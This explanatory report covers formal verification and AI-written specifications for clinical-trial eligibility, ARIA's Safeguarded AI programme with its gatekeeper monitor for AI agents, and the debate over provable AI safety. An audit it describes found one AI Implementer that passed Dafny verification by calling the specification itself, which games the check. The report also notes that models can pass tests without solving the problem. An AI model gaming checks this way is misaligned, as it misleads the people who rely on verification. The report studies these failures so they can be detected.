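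These rates probably overstate how much the models disagree about meaning, because one role was instructed to read literally and the other to interpret, so their readings should sometimes differ. For the same reason, when swapping GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano changed the result, Maji can't separate the effect of the models' abilities from the effect of their instructions. The overall rates were stable over three runs, but only 51% to 72% of documents, depending on the pair of models, had the same outcome every time.

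Across the four pairs, 144 results passed the verifier, and two further audits flagged two of them. The first audit searched each program for a direct call to the specification and found one. The Implementer had noted that it saw no numerical thresholds in the text, and its program returned the specification's own answer. Dafny accepted the program because the two answers could never differ. Removing this case lowers the third pair's rate from 14.3% to 13.2%. The search would have missed a less direct shortcut.

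The second audit altered each specification, for instance by shifting a boundary or reversing an inequality, and checked that the program no longer passed. This exposed a specification that no patient could satisfy, even though two models had agreed on it with a valid proof. Maji still counts it in the second pair's 53.0%; without it, the figure would be 51.8%.

Neither audit can show whether an agreed reading is right, and the study had no human answers to compare with. A document could also count as agreed after only a partial comparison. In one document, the models gave the same sleep apnoea measure different names, so the comparison covered only body mass index.

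### Comparing readings on concrete patients

Two formalisations of the same protocol are most useful where they differ, because a program can search for a patient whom one admits and the other rejects, and a clinician can judge that case. For example, a clinician who would struggle to review the CKD-EPI formula can still say whether the 75-year-old woman in the first table should be in the trial.

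The best evidence for this approach comes from programming. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they differ and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The size of the gain may differ for clinicians, who would be less familiar with the formulas than developers are with code, but more familiar with the cases.

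The comparison can't find errors that both readings share, and language models share many. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models made more similar errors. Adding models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

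Suppose two models each misread 20% of criteria and, when both are wrong, choose the same wrong reading 60% of the time. If their mistakes are otherwise independent, 3.6% of the readings they agree on are wrong. If both models make all their mistakes on the hardest quarter of the criteria, the figure is 11%.

### Changing the program to test the specification

A specification can also be too loose. A program that rejects every patient satisfies the requirement "if the program declares a patient eligible, the patient's kidney function is at least 50". To rule out such a program, the requirement has to be "the program declares a patient eligible exactly when the patient's kidney function is at least 50".

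Experts miss this kind of error. Lahiri gives an example in which reviewers rated as strong a specification for finding the common elements of two lists, although a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. Verified systems in real use have had similar faults. The specification for IronFleet, a verified distributed system, didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so the proof still went through when researchers switched off the removal of duplicate requests.

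Mutation testing looks for such faults by changing the program and checking whether it still meets the specification. In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) applied 40 kinds of change to 794 Dafny programs. They examined 284 of the changed programs that still passed and found five weak specifications. Many changed programs pass because they do the same thing as the original, so someone has to pick out the ones that reveal a weak specification.

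*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for weak specifications. The tool looks for a changed version of a program that still meets the specification but gives a different answer from the original on some input. The changed program and that input form a certificate that the specification is weak, which anyone can check by running both programs. One specification for counting the rungs to add to a ladder required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always answered zero met it, even for a ladder that needed 462 more rungs. In one group of benchmark files, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong turned out to be weak.

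A strong specification, in this sense, allows only one output for each input. "Cockcroft–Gault is at least 50" and "CKD-EPI is at least 50" both meet this standard, but the doctors meant at most one of them. Mutation therefore finds missing requirements but not misread ones. Some specifications should allow several outputs, such as a limit on line overloads that lets a grid controller choose among many safe actions.

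### Languages that experts can read

Writing a specification in a restricted language limits the mistakes the writer can make and shortens what the expert has to read. Lahiri reports that 3DGen, a system of AI agents, translated the prose standards for 20 network data formats into a small specialised language. A verified tool then generates the final code from that translation.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, which uses a language model to break a trial's eligibility criteria into small conditions, each linked to its source text. VERDICT marks each condition as observed in the patient's record, filled in by a stated policy, or unresolved. A logic solver then decides whether the patient is eligible and finds the smallest change that would reverse the decision. The solver's reasoning is provably correct for the formal version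 of the case, but the language model can still mistranslate the protocol or the record.

If a condition is unresolved, the solver assumes whatever value would make the patient eligible and lists that assumption. A patient whose record doesn't mention heart attacks therefore counts as eligible, on the assumption that there was no recent one. This makes it easier to find candidates, but it is dangerous if nobody reads the list before the first dose. A hospital could set a stricter policy for criteria that protect patients.

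Restricted languages cannot express some trial criteria. Maji had to drop every criterion without a numerical threshold. *Implementation of inclusion and exclusion criteria in clinical studies in OHDSI ATLAS* tested a tool for defining patient groups and used separate categories for criteria that the tool could express only partly or not at all.

### Who decides the acceptable risk

Even a perfect translation doesn't settle whether the limit should be 50 mL/min or 60. A lower limit admits more patients who might benefit and more who might be injured. Data can help estimate how many patients would fall into each group, but they can't determine how many injuries are worth accepting. Dalrymple and colleagues leave that judgement to society, but in practice the sponsor writes the protocol, and regulators and ethics committees can object to it.

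The choice of formula also affects which groups of patients are wrongly excluded or admitted. NIDDK, a US government institute, reports in *eGFR Equations for Adults* that the 2021 CKD-EPI formula overestimates kidney function by about 4% in non-Black people and underestimates it by about 4% in Black people. If a trial requires a value of at least 50, a Black patient with a true value of 51 would typically be excluded, and a non-Black patient with a true value of 49 admitted. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* cites a study of 340 Black patients in which removing the race adjustment from an older version of the formula raised the number who were ineligible or needed a different dose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. NIDDK leaves it to care teams to allow for such biases case by case, but a formal specification has to state a rule or send the case to a person.

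Suppose a sponsor wants a limit of 60 because side effects could ruin its drug's chances, the trial's doctors want 50, and a patient group wants 40 because its members have no other treatment. Adopting the strictest limit, 60, gives the sponsor its way and turns away patients who would accept the risk, though it sounds cautious. The average is 50, but the sponsor could raise it to 60 by asking for 90. The median is also 50 and stays there however much the sponsor exaggerates, but it doesn't account for how much each side has to lose.

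The protocol could instead set two limits, so that nobody below 40 may join and patients between 40 and 60 decide together with their doctor. A verifier can then prove that the program never admits anyone below 40, or anyone between 40 and 60 without a recorded decision, but it can't prove that the patient understood the risk.

Formalisation does make such disputes more concrete. The three sides can look at the patients who would qualify under one limit but not another, which is harder when the criterion is only "adequate".

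### Cheaper specifications or more unread ones

AI makes specifications much cheaper to write. The model calls in Maji's reported experiments cost about $5 in total. The specifications can also be useful. Lahiri cites a test on large Java projects in which conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs, including some that an established tool had missed. A hospital that could never pay an expert to formalise each protocol could afford several AI-written drafts and a search for patients on whom the drafts give different results.

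Lahiri warns that AI already produces code faster than people can review it, and the same can happen with specifications. If a clinician needs 20 minutes to check the draft for one protocol, checking 1,000 drafts takes about 333 hours. A proof may make the problem worse by making an unread specification seem authoritative. StatClaim's design files carry the same risk.

The saving is therefore real only if people spend the time on the right cases. They can start with the patients on whom the drafts disagree, but they also need to check a random sample of the criteria on which the drafts agree. If they check 59 such criteria and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. A 5% rate is still too high for a trial with ten criteria, because the chance of at least one error would be 40% if errors are independent. Reducing that chance to 5% requires an error rate of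 about 0.5%, and to show that with the same confidence, people would have to check about 600 criteria and find no errors.

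## The UK Safeguarded AI programme and the dispute over its approach

In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. ARIA planned projects to try the approach in sectors such as power grids, supply chains and clinical trials. In 2026 it dropped the second round of those projects and turned to cybersecurity. None of the projects it funded on grids, supply chains or trials appears to have published a proven bound.

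### The gatekeeper

The plan in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for application projects, centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that monitors other AI agents and keeps their behaviour safe. Dei Vilkinsons, who runs the software company HASH, gives an example in a programme notebook hosted by Ink & Switch, a research lab. A vaccine shipment is late, and its container is warming towards the permitted limit. An AI controller can let the shipment continue, hold it in cold storage, change its route or send replacement stock. A gatekeeper for that controller would take four steps:

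1. Experts and AI systems write a world model, covering the batch's temperature history, the weather, travel times, demand and spare stock.
2. They write a specification, for example that the probability of delivering a spoiled batch is at most ε.
3. An AI system finds a controller that keeps waste, delay and cost low, along with a certificate that it meets the specification in the world model.
4. A small, trusted program checks the certificate before anyone uses the controller.

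The value of ε has to suit the number of shipments. If ε is one in 1,000 per shipment, a distributor making 50,000 shipments a year could still deliver an average of 50 spoiled batches annually.

HASH writes its world models as Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places. A token can represent a batch, and the places can be a lorry, a warehouse and quarantine. In HASH's version, a token also carries quantities that change continuously and at random, such as temperature. A program can simulate the net or search it for forbidden states, such as a spoiled batch leaving quarantine.

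ARIA divided the programme into three strands. The first would build the languages for writing models and specifications and the program that checks certificates. The second would train AI systems to use these tools. The third would apply them, and was meant to challenge the claim that guaranteed safe AI adds no economic value beyond mainstream AI. Its most ambitious goal was to have an operator using such a system in real work by 2028.

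Gatekeepers were purely hypothetical in August 2024, according to t3n's *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“*, a German news report on Yoshua Bengio joining the programme as scientific director. The report also says that formal verification had so far worked only on fairly small systems.

### How the three sectors meet ARIA's criteria

ARIA set seven criteria for an application area. Three concern whether the problems come in a range of sizes, whether users need high trust before they adopt AI, and whether developers can deal with bias in the data. The other four are harder to meet:

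- **Known science:** the difficulty comes from many moving parts or slow computation, not from unsolved scientific questions or poor measurements.
- **Predictability:** small differences in the starting conditions don't swamp the forecast.
- **Existing baseline:** there is a current method to compare with.
- **Value:** full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

The table applies them to the cases in the earlier sections.

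| Criterion | Power grids | Supply chains | Clinical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known science | Yes for power flow, only partly for equipment | Yes for processes, no for demand | Yes for false positives, no for the toxicity of a new drug |
| Predictability | Good until equipment starts to disconnect | Good for ordinary demand, poor for disasters | Good for random assignment, poor for individual patients |
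| Existing baseline | Conventional solvers, droop control | Ordering formulas | Stopping boundaries, the 3+3 rule |
| Value in the billions | Plausible | Plausible | Unclear |

Clinical trials include both the best and the worst fits for quantitative safety guarantees. Random assignment is enough to guarantee a limit on false positives, but a limit on overdoses depends on how toxicity rises with the dose, which researchers run the trial to find out.

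Of the three domains, power grids have the best equations, but investigators of the Iberian blackout could not determine why some generation disconnected. According to ARIA's call, if an area is hard to measure in enough detail, that is a sign that it is unsuitable.

Comparing AI with a baseline makes it easy to see when AI adds little. Conventional solvers are already fast enough to set generator output every five minutes, and a simple rule for reordering stock beat every learned policy in SafeOR-Gym's inventory problem.

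Most of the value estimates are totals for a whole problem. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, a report on its work for ARIA, cites €4 billion a year in wasted vaccines in Europe and more than $35 billion a year in worldwide losses from medicines getting too warm or too cold. Better decisions could prevent only some of this, though preventing even a tenth of the vaccine waste would save €400 million a year. For grids, the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that flexible use of electricity could save $270 billion in network reinforcement worldwide by 2040. ARIA now puts the benefits in domains like these at hundreds of millions of pounds a year, which would still add up to billions over a decade.

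### The funded projects

ARIA set aside £5.4 million for about ten first-phase teams. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) lists the number of teams as nine, which would average £600,000 per team if ARIA spent the full amount. The announcements by ARIA and the teams don't give individual project budgets.

Thomas Morstyn at Oxford leads the grid project, SAGEflex. It coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries in homes using multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn to act together. According to the university, grid operators have not adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees. The team set out to develop safety specifications, a series of test problems and a software platform.

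A specification for SAGEflex has to cover what the devices do together. If a million 5-kilowatt home batteries start charging at once, demand rises by 5,000 MW, about two and a half times the generation that disconnected in the three large steps before the Iberian grid lost synchronism. SAGEflex does not appear to have published any results yet.

HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025) describes the supply-chain project, SAILS, as a partnership between HASH and Oxford computer scientists. The team held more than 100 interviews with over 80 people at more than 40 pharmaceutical companies, built mathematical models of supply processes, and generated artificial data to test them. Its report contains no proof or measured bound.

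The interviews did reveal several obstacles. Much of the data was hard to obtain, and suppliers were sometimes unable or unwilling to share theirs. Planners hadn't written down their reasons for important decisions. Many people didn't want full automation soon and preferred to approve or change each recommendation. When they couldn't see the reasoning behind a recommendation, they often repeated the analysis by hand, which cancelled the time saved.

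HASH's draft safety requirements also need work before anyone can prove that a system meets them. One requires the system to always correctly detect when a shipment gets too warm, which no system with fallible sensors can do. Another, for planning factory capacity, reads "Significant investment is made in increasing supply which is not required". HASH evidently meant the opposite, but a verifier would check the requirement as written.

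The clinical trials project is a partnership between Lindus Health, a company that runs trials, and Nobuko Yoshida's research group at Oxford. It aims to recommend trial designs with verifiable safety guarantees. The company's announcement (Lindus Health, 2025) doesn't specify whether the guarantees would bound false positives, injuries or something else, and the project does not appear to have published results.

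In the first phase, ARIA asked the teams for test problems, data, requirements and a credible path to deployment, with models written by hand. ARIA planned for proofs to come in a second phase, so the lack of them doesn't mean the teams failed. Two to four teams would share either £8.4 million or £8.2 million in that second phase (ARIA's call gives both figures).

### Why ARIA changed course

That second phase never opened. ARIA first changed the machine-learning strand, for which it had planned a single £18 million grant. Applications closed on 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said he would probably have rejected every applicant. Each leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the skills the grant was meant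 to develop. ARIA cancelled the strand and expanded the toolkit to cover software, hardware and systems of several AI agents.

In 2026 ARIA cancelled the second phase of applications too, for reasons given in an update on its *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA had wanted to show that companies could offer powerful AI through gatekeepers at much lower risk than through a general chat service. This assumed that developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available. ARIA concluded that the assumption was false, and a safer channel does little good if people can get the same capabilities without it. ARIA allowed the first-phase projects to finish and was considering extending a few of them.

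Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would instead help society withstand the effects of AI. The £18 million went to the toolkit. Cybersecurity comes first, and energy, supply chains and medical devices are to follow as the tools mature. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether it will call for applications again that year.

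Cybersecurity has practical advantages. Dalrymple points out that feedback is faster in information technology, and the need is growing because AI makes sophisticated attacks easier. There is also a precedent in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It used formally verified software in systems that included a manned helicopter, and the verified parts withstood expert attackers.

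In 2024 ARIA left verified software out of its applications call because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable. ARIA wanted to show that guarantees could work for physical systems, which was less widely accepted. The new plan postpones that test, so the programme has so far produced little evidence on whether they can.

The first cybersecurity call, which closed on 1 July 2026, offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds verified software, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). That is roughly four to six times the average funding for a first-phase application project. ARIA has not yet announced the winners. It has since opened a rolling call, and its *Funding opportunities* page lists £20 million for three to six teams, with a deadline of 31 October 2026 for the next batch.

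Some work on physical systems continues. Vilkinsons (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, reports that HASH is testing its tools with chemical and pharmaceutical companies and wants partners in other industries. He says HASH hopes to add proofs of safety to its platform. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), an interview from June, he says company data often leave out the decisions that shape how a supply chain works, so no one can build a realistic simulation without the people who make those decisions.

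### The case for proofs and the case against

ARIA's changes leave open whether mathematical guarantees can make AI safe. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro take the strongest position, arguing that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A system cleverer than its testers might pass every test and still cause harm later, but it can't do what is mathematically impossible, so a valid proof still constrains it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to write the proofs, and to extract what neural networks have learned and turn it into ordinary code that people can verify.

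Dalrymple and colleagues make a more limited claim, since their guarantees hold relative to a world model. They see models and proofs as ranging from weak to strong, and argue that even partial progress toward stronger ones is useful.

Andrew Dickson disputes the stronger hopes for formal verification in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof needs a complete set of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't provide for most real situations. Even with the rules, someone would have to measure the state of the world accurately enough for the proof to apply. Dickson concludes that we should be very sceptical of promises of strong near-term guarantees against major AI threats.

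Both sides accept that a proof is about a model. They disagree about whether anyone can make δ, the probability that the model is invalid, small enough for the bound P(H) ≤ ε + δ to be useful.

### Incomplete models

When a general-purpose AI assistant answers a chemist's question, whether the answer leads to harm depends on what the chemist does with it, what the resulting substance does in the human body and how other people respond. No one has equations for all this, so Dickson's objection applies in full.

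Supporters reply that a model can be conservative, which means it only has to include what actually happens among the possibilities it allows. This works when the unknown is a number with known limits, like the grid's sensitivity in the voltage example, but fails when the model leaves out a mechanism, such as solar farms disconnecting at high voltage.

Conservative models can also block safe actions. In Xia's tests of an AI agent on a power grid, where all the requests were close to the limit, a 1% safety margin blocked every safe one. For the chemist's assistant, a model that accounted for every possibility nobody can rule out would forbid almost any answer, making the assistant useless even though the guarantee was valid.

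Narrow domains avoid much of this problem. A stock-ordering system can only place orders, so its world model needs to cover little beyond demand, deliveries and storage. The objection still applies to disasters such as the flood that caused the 2024 shortage of intravenous fluids. In clinical trials, it is weak against a false-positive limit in a well-run randomised trial but strong against a limit on overdoses.

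### Missing data about the physical world

The amount of data a guarantee needs depends on whether errors grow or shrink. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately would extend the forecast by only 6.6 days, because errors grow tenfold in about 3.3 doublings. ARIA's list of possible applications included weather prediction, which seems hard to reconcile with its criterion of predictability.

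A good feedback controller, by contrast, shrinks the error at every step, so a wrong starting value soon stops mattering. It still needs accurate readings as it runs, but not the complete state of the grid in advance. Dickson's point about initial data is therefore weaker for a controller like this than for a long forecast.

Supply chains and clinical trials have a different data problem. Unrecorded requests can bias supply chain records, and patients who drop out can bias trial records. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't correct the bias.

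Supporters also rely on runtime monitoring. Ammann's plan for physical systems uses the same three parts as the Simplex architecture and requires a single proof covering all three. A monitor helps only if someone can still prevent the harm when it raises the alarm. A grid operator may be able to reverse a switching action within minutes, but a hospital that learns of a flooded factory may find that every other supplier has sold out. Stopping a dose-finding trial doesn't undo a fatal reaction, and a general-purpose assistant can't take back instructions it has given for making a weapon.

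### Claims that nobody can state formally

A proof also needs a formal statement of what counts as harm. For a general-purpose assistant, nobody has defined "harmless" in terms a verifier could check, and people disagree about what the word should mean.

This objection is much weaker in the three sectors, where operators already measure line overloads, stockouts, false positives and severe side effects. Specification errors still occur, as with "adequate kidney function", but experts can look for them one case at a time. The objection is stronger for broader promises. For example, HASH wants a system for supply disruptions to avoid "disproportionate harm" to any region or group of patients. Someone would have to decide how much harm is disproportionate before a verifier could check that.

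### Can AI make proofs cheap enough?

Another, more practical objection is that formal methods have seldom moved from promising research into everyday engineering, as even supporters admit in SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. One reason is that the effort needed to prove software correct has grown quickly with the size of the system.

ARIA's current plan depends on AI to reduce this cost. An AI agent proposes a proof, and a small checking program accepts it or shows where it fails. If the proof fails, the agent tries again, and thousands of agents can work in parallel. Only the checker has to be trustworthy. Dalrymple expects the same feedback to be useful for training AI. A model can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the problem, but a proof has to cover every case.

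Cheaper proofs don't reduce the cost of agreeing the world model and specification. Suppose a guarantee costs £1 million, with £700,000 spent on the proof and £300,000 on agreeing the model and specification. If AI cuts the cost of the proof by 90%, the total falls to £370,000, and even a 99% cut leaves it at £307,000. Ammann recognises this and funds tools that help people write and check specifications. She expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs.

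AI also can't prove a false claim. Tests by Giraud and colleagues had already found large violations in some of their grid networks, so proving a bound below those violations would require a different network.

Clinical trials may benefit sooner. StatClaim lacked formal proofs for the regression tests in a lung disease trial, but the statistics behind those tests are well established, and many other trials could reuse the proofs. An AI system that wrote them would save work, although a statistician would still have to check that each theorem matched the trial.

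### Whether there is enough time

For general-purpose AI, the proofs would also have to be ready before the systems they are meant to control. Dalrymple has become pessimistic about this. He told the Guardian, as reported in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable would probably not be ready in time, given the economic pressure. He sees controlling and limiting the damage as the next best option.

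The operators of a grid or a clinical trial have much more reason to wait for a safety guarantee than a company racing to release a general-purpose model. They already have methods that work, so they can keep using them until a new controller comes with a bound they accept.
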